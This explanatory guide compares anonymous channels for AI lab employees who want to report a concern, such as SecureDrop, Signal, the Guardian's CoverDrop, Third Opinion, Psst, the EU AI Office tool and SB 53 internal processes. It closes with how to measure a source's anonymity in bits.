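The developers considered storing the source's keys on the server, encrypted with her codename. But a newspaper's SecureDrop may have one or two users a day, so anyone watching the server could tell from a new file that a new source had made contact. The same file would reveal little on a service with millions of users.

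They also considered letting every visitor download all the messages and try to decrypt each one. The server would not need accounts, because only the intended recipient's key could decrypt a message. But any stranger could count the messages, and an intelligence agency could copy them every day and wait for a quantum computer powerful enough to break the encryption. The articles might be old news by then, but the sources would probably still want to stay anonymous.

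The new protocol instead has the server hand out small encrypted clues. Suppose three messages are waiting, one of them for the researcher, and the server always sends 500 clues. The process then goes as follows:

1. She opens the site and enters her codename, and her browser requests the clues.
2. The server sends 500 clues, of which three correspond to real messages. The rest are dummies that look the same.
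3. Her browser tries to decrypt all 500. It succeeds with one, which contains the information needed to find her message.
4. Her browser downloads that message and decrypts it.

A stranger who requests clues also receives 500, but can't decrypt any of them or tell whether the server has three messages or none. The server generates new clues for every request, so comparing Monday's set with Tuesday's doesn't reveal whether a message arrived in between. The server doesn't need information about which message belongs to whom.

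In *The SecureDrop Protocol*, Berra, Linker and colleagues (2026) analysed the design mathematically. They modelled it in Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks in which someone intercepts, replays or alters messages. This analysis assumes the encryption is unbreakable and looks for faults in how the steps fit together. They also wrote game-based proofs, which define what counts as a win for an attacker and show that winning would require breaking one of the underlying cryptographic methods. The encryption combines a conventional method with one designed to resist quantum computers, so an agency that stored messages to decrypt later would have to break both. The protocol also makes messages deniable, so the cryptography doesn't produce proof of who wrote them. In tests, the protocol ran fast enough for practical use in a browser.

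These proofs cover the protocol, but programmers can still make mistakes in implementing it. The 2017 flaw was in an installer, which a proof about messages would not have covered. Encrypting in a browser is also risky because the browser gets its encryption code from the website. Someone who controlled the server could send the researcher altered code that copied her message before encrypting it. This is one reason the developers have long advised turning JavaScript off. WEBCAT, their project to address this risk, lets a browser check a site's code cryptographically before trusting it. The Freedom of the Press Foundation has asked volunteers to test an early version.

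End-to-end encryption would also let newsrooms rent a server from a cloud company. Berra and colleagues hope this will make SecureDrop available to organisations that can't maintain their own server. But renting would weaken the protection that comes from owning the server, because an investigator could serve a secret order on the cloud company. The company couldn't read the messages, but it could probably record when traffic reached the server, which is half of what traffic correlation requires.

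Sources can't use the new protocol yet. At the end of 2025, the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *SecureDrop looking back at 2025* placed it "further out on the horizon". Berra and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that work to integrate it would begin that year. SecureDrop's 3 December 2026 update made small improvements to the existing journalist application. A source who uploads a document still has to trust the newsroom's server with the readable text.

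### Before the upload and after the download

SecureDrop's threat model assumes that no malware is running on the source's computer. Monitoring software on a work laptop has much the same effect, since it can record the screen or keystrokes before anything reaches Tor. If the researcher copies the schedule from the file server to a USB stick and submits it from a clean computer at a café, SecureDrop protects the submission, but the lab may already have a record of the copying.

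Encryption preserves whatever is in the file. A photograph of a screen can show the time, an open chat window or the name of the logged-in user, and the file may contain details of the phone that took it. Journalists can remove hidden data on the Secure Viewing Station or the Workstation before they publish, but the newsroom has already received the original by then, and removing hidden data doesn't change the words in the document.

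All journalist accounts share one inbox. The developers recommend that one to three people check it regularly, so the researcher can't be sure that only the reporter she chose will read her message. After a journalist prints the photograph or exports it to another computer, SecureDrop no longer protects it, and a colleague can forward it.

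## What do Signal and other encrypted messengers hide, and what do they leave visible?

Conversation through SecureDrop is slow, and many reporters prefer an encrypted messenger. The Guardian journalists whom Hugenroth and colleagues interviewed clearly favoured Signal, a free app run by a US non-profit. They liked its disappearing messages, trusted the non-profit, and often asked sources to switch to it from SecureDrop. Signal protects the text of messages very well, but it is less good at hiding that two people are in contact and has little control over what their phones store.

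### How Signal changes its keys

The researcher's phone and the reporter's phone each hold private keys, and each has left matching public keys on Signal's server. When she writes to him, the two phones do roughly the following:

1. Her phone fetches his public keys and combines them with its own private keys to calculate a shared secret. His phone calculates the same secret when the first message arrives. Signal's server can't, because it has no private keys.
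2. Both phones derive a message key from the secret. They use it for one message and then delete it.
3. Before the next message, both phones replace the secret with a hash of it, which nobody can practically reverse, and delete the old one.
4. When the other person replies, the phones also exchange fresh public keys and mix a new secret into the sequence.

Someone who steals a phone's encryption keys on Friday can't use them to decrypt Thursday's messages, even with a recording of the encrypted traffic. This property is called forward secrecy. The thief also loses access to later messages once the phones have mixed a new secret into their keys, unless the thief interferes with that exchange.

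In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced computer-checked proofs that Signal's code has both properties in one-to-one chats, even if an attacker controls the network and Signal's servers. *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats* (anoni.net, 2026) reports that AI agents wrote the proofs, which run to about 6.5 million lines, and that the work took five people four weeks. The proofs assume that both people already have each other's genuine keys. If the researcher copies a number from a fake tips page, Signal will still encrypt her message, but the impostor who receives it will be able to read it.

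The rest of the app can also have flaws. *Message Injection Attacks Against Signal* (Truong, Terzo and Paterson, 2026) reports two ways to insert messages into Signal conversations, both through poorly documented features that earlier mathematical analyses had missed. Signal has since patched both flaws.

### What Signal can give an investigator

Signal has published eight legal demands for user data since 2016. According to Signal's *Government Requests*, it can produce only the date and time a user registered and the date their account last connected. In October 2026, federal prosecutors in Washington asked about four phone numbers. Three had no Signal account, and Signal supplied those two facts about the fourth. An earlier subpoena, which Signal (2026) published in March, listed 37 numbers. Seven had no account, 24 had no data from the relevant period, and Signal produced data for the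 other six.

Prosecutors need a phone number before they can ask Signal about an account, and Signal has no list of people who wrote to a particular reporter. The date an account was registered can still help identify a source. If the researcher joined Signal two days before the article appeared, and her eleven colleagues in the launch channel either joined years ago or never did, the date suggests that she was the source.

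Signal long required everyone to register with a phone number, partly because numbers cost money and so deter spammers. In 2024 it added usernames, which let a researcher start a chat with a reporter without revealing her own number, though Signal still has it. In September 2026, it began testing registration without a phone number in its Android app, for a one-time payment of about $3. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Signal introduces registration without a phone number* explains that Signal doesn't link the payment to the account.

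The payment goes through Google Play, however, so Google has a record of who bought a Signal registration and when. Torpey (2026) points out in *Signal Finally Lets You Skip the Phone Number* that a government could compare the time of purchase with the time Signal created an account. If the buyer works at Google DeepMind, their employer holds the payment record. People who already have a Signal account can't yet remove their number.

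### What the phones keep

Forward secrecy doesn't protect messages from someone who picks up an unlocked phone and reads them. The researcher and the reporter each have a copy of the conversation, and the researcher controls only her own. Disappearing messages limit how long both copies last, but the reporter may have taken a screenshot or copied the text into his notes.

Signal doesn't store a readable copy of a lab employee's contacts. But if she saves a reporter's name in her phone's address book, the phone may back it up to Apple or Google.

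Signal lets people use one account on a phone and several computers, and the sender's app encrypts a separate copy of each message for each linked device. If the researcher once linked her work laptop to chat with friends, her conversation with the reporter will appear on it too. She also can't tell who has access to the reporter's desktop computer.

The FBI recovered the text of Signal messages from a defendant's iPhone after the owner had deleted the app, because the phone had kept notifications it should have erased. Privacy Guides' *Apple Releases Patch for the Signal Notification Issue* (2026) describes the fix Apple released in April. The update also deletes copies already saved on the phone, according to *That terrible Signal exploit has been fixed*. Signal users can avoid the problem by setting notifications to show neither the sender's name nor the text.

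### Sealed sender

A messenger has to know where to deliver a message, but it doesn't necessarily have to know who sent it. In 2018, Signal introduced sealed sender, which jlund (2018), in *Technology preview*, compares to posting a package with no return address. It works in four steps:

1. The researcher's phone gets a short-lived certificate from Signal that vouches for her identity.
2. Her phone encrypts the message as usual, then encrypts the message and the certificate together in an outer envelope that only the reporter can open.
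3. Her phone gives the envelope to the server without logging in. It includes a delivery token, a code that shows she is allowed to send the reporter sealed messages.
4. The reporter's phone opens the envelope and checks the certificate, so he knows who wrote to him.

Sealed sender is least reliable when a source most needs it, which is when she first contacts a reporter. The delivery token it requires comes from the reporter's profile key, which his phone shares with his contacts and with people whose messages he has accepted. A source who has never written to him doesn't have that key, so her first message goes to the server with her account attached unless he has chosen to accept sealed messages from anyone.

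Even when an encrypted message doesn't name its sender, it arrives from an IP address at a particular time. jlund acknowledged in 2018 that Signal still had work to do on concealing both the address and the timing.

*Improving Signal's Sealed Sender* (Martiny, Kaptchuk and colleagues, 2021) showed how to identify a sender from timing alone. When a researcher's message reaches a reporter, the reporter's phone automatically sends back a delivery receipt. The receipt hides its sender too, but the server has to know which account to deliver it to, and that account is the researcher's. Someone who controls the server can note which accounts receive something just after each message to the reporter and see which account keeps appearing.

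If Signal had 100 million users and 1% of them happened to receive something in the few seconds after any given message, one message to the reporter would leave about a million candidates. A second would leave 10,000, a third 100, and a fourth one. After a fifth, the expected number of people still on the list by coincidence would be 0.01, while the researcher would be on it every time. Some people receive far more messages than others, so the real method also adjusts for how busy each account normally is. In models and simulations, Martiny and colleagues could link two people after as few as five messages. Tor or a VPN doesn't prevent this, because the attack tracks accounts rather than internet addresses. *Poster* (2023), a short conference paper, extends the attack to group chats.

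An AI lab can't carry out this attack from outside. It would have to run Signal's server, break into it, or force Signal to start recording delivery times. Signal's policy is not to keep these records, but sealed sender doesn't prevent it from collecting them.

### What delivery receipts reveal to a stranger

A second attack on delivery receipts requires only the target's phone number and a messaging account. Gegenhuber, Günther and colleagues (2024) found in *Careless Whisper* that Signal and WhatsApp return a receipt even for a reaction to a message that doesn't exist. If a stranger sends such a reaction, like a thumbs-up, the target's phone confirms that it arrived but doesn't display it. The stranger can repeat this about once a second on Signal, and much faster on WhatsApp, and time each receipt.

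How quickly a receipt arrives depends on what the phone is doing. On an iPhone with WhatsApp, a receipt took about two seconds when the screen was off, one second when it was on, and a third of a second when WhatsApp was open. The researchers saw similar patterns on Signal. Each linked device sends its own receipt, so an attacker can also tell when a particular computer comes online.

The researchers tried this on a member of their team, using WhatsApp. They could tell when he turned off his home computer, walked to the office with his phone on the mobile network, joined the office Wi-Fi at 19:45 and started a work laptop, which they identified as a Mac. Threema, a Swiss messenger they also tested, didn't allow this silent probing.

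An employer has its staff's phone numbers, and many reporters publish theirs. In principle, a lab could probe the reporter's phone and the phones of the dozen people who knew about the skipped test, and look for an employee who often had Signal open at the same time as the reporter. Gegenhuber and colleagues did not test whether this would work. The probes would not reveal what anyone wrote. Because many people have a messenger open at any given moment, the lab would need a long conversation to find a convincing match.

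Gegenhuber and colleagues reported the problem to Signal and to WhatsApp's owner, Meta, in September 2024. By August 2025, Signal had not replied and Meta had only passed the report to its engineers, although a related leak in the browser version of WhatsApp had been fixed. By December, tracking software that used the technique was publicly available, according to heise's *WhatsApp and Signal*. WhatsApp users can block unknown accounts that send too many messages. Signal's developers pointed to an existing setting that stops people from finding an account by its phone number. That helps against strangers, but probably not against a colleague who already has a Signal chat with the source. In March 2026, a user asked the makers of a modified Signal app for a way to turn receipts off and knew of no fix from Signal itself, according to a copy of the request on longform.social.

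### WhatsApp and email

WhatsApp encrypts messages in much the same way as Signal, but its owner, Meta, collects more information about users. The Daily Dot reported in 2021 that WhatsApp could give police a user's name, internet address, email address, profile photo and address book. Other messaging services commonly record who wrote to whom and when, according to The Intercept's *Subpoena to Encrypted App Provider Highlights Overbroad FBI Requests for Information* (2016). An AI researcher at Meta who contacts a reporter on WhatsApp is using her employer's servers.

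| Information | Signal | WhatsApp | Ordinary email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of a message | Only the two people's devices can read it | Only the two people's devices can read it | The email companies can read it, as can the employer on a work account |
| Who wrote to whom | Signal can see the recipient but usually not the sender's name | WhatsApp can see both | The email companies can see both |
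| Internet address | Signal can see it during a connection but has not produced it under subpoena | WhatsApp can hand it over | The email company can usually hand it over |
| Address book | Signal has no readable copy | WhatsApp can hand it over | The email company often has a copy |

Some email services, such as Proton Mail, offer end-to-end encryption. The Guardian's journalists used them when a source didn't want to share a phone number. The email company still needs the recipient's address to deliver a message.

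### Hiding among newspaper readers

CoverDrop is designed to hide who is in contact with whom by making the apps of people who have nothing to report send the same kind of messages as a source's app. The Guardian's news app has included it since April 2025, under the name Secure Messaging. The code is public so that other newsrooms can use it, according to the University of Cambridge, which helped develop it.

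A message from the researcher travels as follows:

1. She opens the Guardian's app, chooses Secure Messaging from the menu and writes to a reporter. The app encrypts her message for him, then encrypts it again for the CoverNode, a server on the Guardian's own premises. It puts the result in a queue in place of a dummy message.
2. After she leaves the app, it waits for a random time, typically about ten minutes, and sends the first two messages in the queue. Every other reader's app does this too, but almost all of them send two dummies. All the messages are the same size.
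3. The CoverNode removes the outer layer of encryption and throws away the dummies. It shuffles the real messages, adds new dummies to make up a batch of fixed size, and publishes the batch.
4. Each participating journalist's app downloads the whole batch and tries to decrypt every message. Only the reporter she chose can decrypt hers.

Replies go through the CoverNode in the same way. Every reader's app downloads them, so the download doesn't show who is expecting one.

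Hugenroth and colleagues give an example with invented but plausible numbers. A news app has 5 million daily readers, who together send journalists up to 100 real messages an hour, or 2,400 a day. If the app sent messages only when someone had written one, an observer who saw a message leave the researcher's phone would know that she was one of at most 2,400 people who had contacted a journalist that day. With CoverDrop, her phone's traffic looks like that of every other reader, so her anonymity set, as far as network traffic goes, grows to 5 million. Even if each of the 2,400 messages came from a different person, only about one reader in 2,000 wrote to a journalist that day, and watching her connection gives the observer no reason to think she was one of them.

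The lab's list still has a dozen names. If four of those people use the Guardian's app, the lab can't tell from their traffic which of them wrote to the paper, or whether any did. If the researcher is the only one with the app, or installed it the week before the story, having it may attract suspicion. The app's CoverDrop system protects her best if she was already a regular reader.

The app also helps if someone seizes a source's phone. It creates an encrypted file of the same size for every reader, so the file doesn't show whether she has ever written to a journalist. This works only against someone who copies the phone once, because comparing two copies made at different times could reveal a change.

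The cover traffic makes conversation slow. In the same example, a message waits another 17 to 30 minutes on average at the CoverNode, and the researcher's app checks for replies at most once every 24 hours. If she asks a question on Monday, she could easily wait until Wednesday to see the answer. Each message must fit into 512 bytes after compression, which is usually enough for a little over 800 characters, or a long paragraph. She can't send the photograph of the schedule, so the reporter would have to direct her to SecureDrop or ask her to mail a printed copy.

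CoverDrop also needs many readers. In the example, the CoverNode waits for at least 100,000 incoming messages before it publishes a batch. With 5 million daily readers who each open the app twice, that takes less than ten minutes, although the CoverNode normally waits longer to collect more. A specialist AI publication with 5,000 daily readers would receive only 20,000 messages a day, so reaching 100,000 would take five days. Its CoverNode could publish sooner, but then each real message would be mixed with far fewer others.

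### Choosing between a messenger and SecureDrop

Signal's main advantage is speed. The reporter can answer within minutes, ask what "waived" means, call the researcher and gradually earn her trust. At the Guardian, reporters can't log in to SecureDrop, so a small technical team passes messages back and forth, which adds to the delay. If the exchange is too slow for the reporter to check the story before the model launches, it may not be published.

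SecureDrop separates the source from her message more thoroughly than Signal does. She doesn't use an account she already had or uses for anything else, and the newsroom never receives a phone number, a payment record or her internet address. On Signal, a username can hide her number from the reporter, but the account is still tied to a phone she carries every day, and the reporter's phone has a record of the chat.

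A researcher who is willing to give the reporter her name and is mainly worried about her employer can reasonably use Signal on a personal phone that the lab doesn't manage. SecureDrop is the better choice if she wants to stay unknown to the reporter or fears that someone will seize the reporter's phone. It is also the safer place to start if she is unsure, because she can move to Signal later, while moving from Signal to SecureDrop won't erase the earlier contact.

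## Which anonymous channels are open to AI lab staff, and what can each operator see?

SecureDrop and Signal suit a researcher who has already decided to talk to a reporter. Other channels suit someone who first wants to check whether a problem, such as a skipped test, is as serious as she thinks, or to give the lab or a regulator a chance to act. Third Opinion, run by the non-profit AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), puts questions from AI lab staff to outside experts. Staff can also leave information for Psst's lawyers in a digital safe. The European Commission has a reporting tool for the EU's AI Act, and a California law, SB 53, requires the largest AI developers to let certain employees report anonymously inside the company. Newsrooms list their own channels on their tip pages.

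In this comparison, "not stated" means that the operator's own description of the channel leaves the question open.

| Channel | Tor | Where encryption happens and who holds the keys | Logs | Replies without a name | What an order could reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third Opinion | Required | On AIWI's server, which stores the keys locked with passwords and the source's code | The software doesn't log internet addresses | Yes, by logging in with the code | Conversations active in the past 21 days |
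| Psst's safe | Optional | In the source's browser; Psst's lawyers hold the key | Not stated by Psst; the original software removes internet addresses | Only if the source leaves a contact, such as a Signal username | Deposits, tags, contact details and the key, unless legal privilege protects them |
| EU tool | Not stated | Not stated by the Commission; the vendor advertises end-to-end encryption | Not stated by the Commission; the vendor says it logs no personal data | Yes, through an inbox | Not stated; at least the reports and inbox messages that staff can read |
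| SB 53 internal process | Company decides | Company decides | Company decides | Yes, at least monthly | The company runs the channel or hires the firm that does, so it may not need an order |
| Newsroom tip page | Required for SecureDrop, optional for most others | SecureDrop: the newsroom's server. Signal: the two phones | SecureDrop: time of the newest message. Signal: registration and last connection dates | Yes, on both | Whatever the newsroom has kept, plus account records from outside companies |

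### Third Opinion and the software behind it

AIWI runs Third Opinion for people who aren't ready to disclose anything. *Third Opinion* gives the example of an employee who worries that his lab doesn't publish its safety tests but asks only whether a lab should. AIWI's staff help him refine the question, find independent experts and relay their answers, which can take weeks. The researcher in the invented case might ask when a developer can reasonably waive a pre-release test. AIWI tells people to imagine a knowledgeable colleague reading the question and trying to work out who sent it. If the researcher follows that advice, even a stolen copy of her question would do her little harm.

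AIWI runs the form on its own server in Germany, and it opens only through Tor. A staff member who uses it gets login credentials instead of email notifications, so she has to check back every day or two. AIWI also proposes a call over anonymous calling software, with the camera off and no real names. She might prefer text, since a recording of her voice could identify her.

The form runs on GlobaLeaks, free software that newsrooms, non-profits and companies use for anonymous reports. GlobaLeaks' *Encryption protocol* describes what happens to a submission:

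1. The researcher sends her report, and the server gives her a random 16-digit receipt.
2. The server creates a pair of keys for her and locks the private key with a secret derived from the receipt.
3. It creates another pair for the report, encrypts the report, and stores copies of the report's private key, one locked for her and one for each recipient.
4. A recipient logs in with a password, which unlocks the recipient's own key and then the report's. The researcher uses her receipt in the same way to read replies.

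There are 10^16 possible receipts, and the software makes each guess take about a second of computing. A thief who copied the database and had a million processors would need about 300 years to try every receipt. The receipt also looks like a phone number, which makes it easier to hide among other notes.

The tool's server creates the keys and encrypts each report after it arrives, although AIWI calls the tool "end-to-end encrypted". Someone who secretly controlled the running server could read new reports and capture receipts as people logged in. GlobaLeaks' threat model describes the encryption more exactly as "end-to-end with the GlobaLeaks platform", meaning that it extends as far as the server.

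SecureDrop's server has the same weakness, but SecureDrop keeps the newsroom's private key on a different machine. GlobaLeaks stores every recipient's key on the server, protected by a password, and has an optional feature called key escrow, which lets an administrator unlock other people's accounts. Its developers recommend escrow in case users lose their passwords, but advise against it where only the recipients should be able to read reports. In its account of its security, AIWI doesn't say whether it uses escrow.

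SecureDrop accepts submissions only through Tor. GlobaLeaks can also run as an ordinary website, where an observer may be able to tell a source from a recipient by their traffic patterns. Its developers call a source who uses an ordinary browser "confidential" rather than "anonymous", even if she gives no name, because others could log her IP address. The software keeps no log of addresses, but it limits how many reports one address can file in an hour, according to GlobaLeaks' *Application security*. It must therefore handle the address briefly, though this isn't the source's own address if she uses Tor.

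A newsroom is supposed to own its SecureDrop server, but anyone can run GlobaLeaks, including an employer's audit department. So a source who learns that a form uses GlobaLeaks still has to find out who runs it and with what settings. AIWI chose strict settings, such as deleting conversations after 21 days of inactivity instead of the default 90.

These settings don't change what is in a file. GlobaLeaks leaves hidden data in uploaded documents by default, because that data may be part of the evidence. According to its threat model, the software also can't protect someone whose material identifies her as its only owner or most recent viewer.

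AIWI could have to hand over a conversation that it hasn't yet deleted. In its *Contact Hub*, a directory of support organisations, AIWI tells people who want help choosing one to leave out the details of their concern, because the conversation isn't legally privileged and could be disclosed in later proceedings. The same presumably applies to Third Opinion, which is a good reason to keep the question general.

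### Psst's safe and Hush Line

Psst's safe, which opened in January 2025, is built on Hush Line, an open-source tip line from the non-profit Science & Design. If the recipient has added a public key, Hush Line uses it to encrypt the message in the sender's browser, so the server never needs the readable text. Otherwise the server encrypts the message, and an intruder who obtained the database key could read it, according to Science & Design's *Hush Line Threat Model*. Hush Line removes internet addresses from its access logs and doesn't timestamp messages. In response to a legal demand, Science & Design could produce a recipient's username, public key and email settings.

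Psst's end-to-end encryption runs in the browser and requires JavaScript, which Psst tells visitors to turn on but SecureDrop advises sources to turn off. A source who follows SecureDrop's advice on Psst's site could therefore lose that protection. Even with JavaScript on, she would have to trust the server to send her browser code that encrypts her submission as promised.

Psst suggests using Tor but doesn't require it. Depositors can ask to speak to a lawyer at once, ask Psst to contact them only if someone else deposits a similar concern, or store a dated record for themselves. The legal team looks for matches by comparing optional tags for the depositor's organisation, department and type of concern. If two deposits seem to match, a lawyer decrypts both to check and contacts each person separately. The lawyers can see the tags before they decrypt anything, and tags naming the lab, the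 launch team and safety testing would already point to a small group.

Matching also depends on other people coming forward. GIJN reported that 55 employees used the test version of the safe in Psst's first year and that Psst found at least one match. The researcher could wait a long time for a second deposit about the same launch.

A lawyer has the decryption key, and an adversary could sue Psst to get it, as TIME pointed out when the safe opened. Psst relies on legal privilege, which protects confidential communication between lawyers and people seeking their advice but can't stop a hacker. Depositors who agree to contact have to confirm that they want legal advice. Psst's instructions don't include this step for someone who stores a record for herself, or any explanation of whether privilege covers that record or who could decrypt it.

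Hush Line carries messages in one direction. A sender can get a private link to a status page with standard replies, but a conversation has to happen on another channel. Psst recommends leaving a Signal or Proton Mail contact. The sender can remain nameless by using a Signal username.

Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab has built prototypes that could reduce how much depositors have to trust Psst. One splits the means of decrypting each deposit among several servers, which decrypt it together only when enough matching reports have arrived, so a court order against one server would not be enough to open a deposit. Another lets a source prove where she works by emailing a coded grocery list from her work account. Her employer's mail system automatically signs outgoing email, and the signature shows that the address is real. But her employer also has a copy of the email, and an investigator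 who knew the trick could search for it.

### The European Commission's tool

The AI Office, which enforces parts of the EU's AI Act, launched its whistleblower tool in November 2025. It is open to people with a professional connection to a company that provides general-purpose AI models, even if they are outside the EU. The European Commission says they can report anonymously, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The AI Office aims to acknowledge a report within seven working days and give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases (Pingen, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, 2026). Three dedicated staff receive all reports and need the source's consent to share identifying information with third parties, according to *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (AIWI, 2025). AIWI advised on the tool's policies but says it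 can't verify the protections in practice.

The Commission's page doesn't mention Tor, logs or encryption keys. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, lists the tool's web address in its guide *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*. The address shows that the tool runs on Integrity Line, a commercial product from EQS Group. In *Security*, EQS Group promises constant encryption, no tracking and no access for EQS itself. The company also advertises "zero personal data logging".

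These are sales claims about the product, and they don't show how the Commission has configured it. EQS Group's *Whistleblowing software that handles the report and the investigation* also describes AI that classifies reports and scores their severity, which requires readable text. EQS may have a secure way to process that text, and the Commission may not use the feature, but a source can't tell from either organization's description.

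The tool is on the ordinary web, and its address contains the word "whistleblower". Encryption hides what a visitor types but usually not the name of the site, so a visit from the office network could stand out in the lab's logs. The researcher would be safer using Tor Browser on her own computer, if the form works in that browser.

She also needs to choose the right form. The Commission has a separate complaints tool for the AI Act, which isn't anonymous, and the two addresses differ by a single word.

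### Newsroom tip pages

A tip page lists several channels, and what the operator can see depends on which one the source picks. Privacy Guides' *Hush Line review* (2026) describes a range from a single Signal or Proton Mail account to a full SecureDrop system. An account costs the newsroom little, but a frightened source may have to create one of her own to make contact, and could easily leave identifying details in it. SecureDrop avoids this problem, but many small newsrooms can't afford it. Hush Line, which falls between the two, needs no account from the source, but a newsroom that uses the hosted version doesn't control the server.

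The Freedom of the Press Foundation asks newsrooms to list basic precautions for sources on the tip page itself.

### The internal channel under SB 53

SB 53's internal reporting rule applies to developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both conditions in January 2026, though others may have met them since.

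SB 53, as published by FindLaw, requires a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports about a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law's transparency rules. The skipped test would probably qualify if the lab's testing policy is part of the safety framework that the law requires it to publish and follow. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in the report.

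SB 53 doesn't define "reasonable", set rules for encryption or logs, or require an outside operator. LawAI notes that a company's own lawyers could run the channel, although their duty is to the company. The law doesn't explicitly forbid the company from trying to identify the person who reported, and LawAI thinks companies will probably be able to do so. California's attorney general also takes reports, but the law doesn't require those reports to be kept anonymous or confidential.

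A researcher can get monthly updates and stay anonymous if the channel has a mailbox that opens with a random code, as GlobaLeaks does. But if she reads the updates on the office network, each month's visit adds an entry to the lab's logs. A lab that wanted to protect her could hire an outside firm to run the mailbox on the firm's own servers, and let staff use it from personal devices, over Tor, without a company login. The firm could also wait a few random days before passing on each report and leave out the time it arrived, so that the lab couldn't match it with network logs. Some companies already outsource part of this. *R&S Speak Up!*, the reporting page of the German electronics manufacturer Rohde & Schwarz, says that EQS runs the reporting system separately from the company's own systems and can't read the reports.

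Restricting who may use a company's reporting channel can make reporters easier to identify. SB 53 requires the channel only for "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks a court could read this as a few members of the safety team or as a large share of the staff, including anyone in information security. If the company checks eligibility through its normal login system, it learns who is reporting. A link shared by all covered employees avoids that, but the company still knows that the report came from one of them. Suppose that twelve people knew about a skipped test and only four of them are covered. A restricted channel narrows the search to those four, while a channel open to all staff leaves all twelve as possible sources and so gives covered employees more protection.

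Even a well-designed mailbox delivers the researcher's words to the people who know the most about the launch. If she mentions the word "waived" on the schedule, she must have seen the schedule or talked to someone who had. To investigate her claim, the lab has to ask who dropped the test and who knew, and it would ask the same dozen people the same questions if it were looking for her. If an investigator then asks through the mailbox whether she saw the schedule or read about the decision in the chat channel, a truthful answer may rule out several of her colleagues as the source.

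An outside firm could pass on a vaguer version of the report, saying only that the lab may have skipped a required test on an upcoming model. The lab would then have to check every planned launch, which takes longer but makes the source harder to identify. This works poorly if the lab has only one launch planned.

SB 53's exception for accused officers and directors doesn't cover lower-ranking managers. If the researcher's report blames the head of the launch team, the law doesn't stop the company from showing it to that manager, who knows how each team member reacted when the test was dropped.

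## Why is anonymity weak when only a few people know a fact?

Even if the researcher's message reaches the reporter without leaving a trace on any network, the lab can list the people who knew what the published article reveals. Berendt and Schiffner (2022), in *Whistleblower protection in the digital age*, call this problem "epistemic non-anonymisability". If a report describes what happened in a meeting, the company usually knows who attended, and the content alone may narrow the suspects to one, even if the message was encrypted. *Why staying anonymous isn't as safe as it seems*, by the British whistleblowing charity Protect, warns that people who use anonymous reporting platforms may assume that leaving out their name is enough.

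### Measuring anonymity in bits

In 1988, the cryptographer David Chaum introduced the idea of an anonymity set, the group of people who could have sent a message, to describe how well a type of network hid the sender. If the set has only one member, the sender has no anonymity.

Researchers often measure anonymity in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that splits the remaining suspects in half. Eight equally likely suspects have three bits of anonymity, because halving eight three times leaves one. In general, n equally likely suspects have log2(n) bits. For the lab's 3,000 staff that is 11.6 bits, so twelve well-chosen questions would be enough to identify any one of them.

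Suspects are seldom equally likely. In 2002, two groups of computer scientists independently proposed a measure that takes this into account, called entropy:

H = −Σ p log2 p

Here p is the probability that the investigator gives to one suspect, and the sum runs over all suspects. Serjantov and Danezis, in *Towards an Information Theoretic Metric for Anonymity*, interpret the result as the number of bits the investigator still needs to identify the person. When all n suspects are equally likely, the formula gives log2(n) again, which is 3.6 bits for twelve suspects. If the investigator gives one of the twelve a 50% probability and suspects the other eleven equally, the entropy falls to 2.7 bits. That is about as much uncertainty as six or seven equally likely suspects would leave, although the investigator has ruled nobody out.

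Serjantov and Danezis argue that the size of the set can be badly misleading. In one of their examples, a relay holds back a few randomly chosen messages each time it forwards a batch. Any message that ever entered the relay might still be inside, so the set of possible senders grows without limit, but almost all of them are very unlikely. Similarly, any of the lab's 3,000 staff might have heard about the skipped test over lunch, but most of them are unlikely sources. If there is a 95% chance that the source is one of the twelve people who opened the schedule, and a 5% chance that it is someone else at the lab, the entropy is 4.3 bits, equivalent to about 19 equally likely suspects.

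The other group, Díaz, Seys and colleagues, divided the entropy by its maximum in *Towards measuring anonymity* (2002) to get a score between 0 and 1. The score can be used to compare networks of different sizes, but it is a poor guide for a source because two equally likely suspects score a perfect 1, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote. A source also needs to consider how likely the top suspect looks, because an employer may act against that person however the remaining probability is spread.

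Díaz and colleagues stress that any such figure holds only for a particular attacker. The Guardian's app can hide the researcher among 5 million readers from someone who watches only network traffic, which gives her 22 bits of anonymity. The lab starts from its own list of twelve people, so she has at most 3.6 bits against it.

### How details narrow the list

Each detail in an article limits the source to a group of people, and the source has to belong to every group. Suppose an article describes the new model's schedule, quotes a remark from a meeting, and makes clear that its source works on the model. The lab can look for employees who appear on the project list, in the file server's access log for the schedule, and on the meeting invitation.

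| What the investigator knows about the source | People who fit | Bits left |
|---|---|---|
| Works at the lab | 3,000 | 11.6 |
| Also works on the project | 60 | 5.9 |
| Also opened the schedule | 12 | 3.6 |
| Also attended the meeting | 3 | 1.6 |

A detail that looks safe by itself can greatly narrow the lab's search when combined with another. If twelve people opened the schedule, 20 people from several teams attended the meeting, and only three did both, then quoting the meeting as well as describing the schedule cuts the list of possible sources from twelve to three, even though the researcher might have thought the quote was the safer detail.

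The sizes of these groups depend partly on how the lab is run. Berendt and Schiffner point out that small meetings, restricted files, access logs and watermarked printouts all shrink the anonymity set. An AI lab may restrict its launch plans to protect them from thieves or competitors. If it lets 12 people open a file instead of 60, anyone who discloses the contents loses 2.3 bits of anonymity, whether or not the lab meant to deter leaks.

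At a lab of 3,000, one employee in 50 works on the project and one in 250 opened the schedule. Everyone who opened the schedule works on the project, so twelve people fit both descriptions. An easy mistake is to multiply the two fractions, which gives one in 12,500 and would mean that probably nobody fits both.

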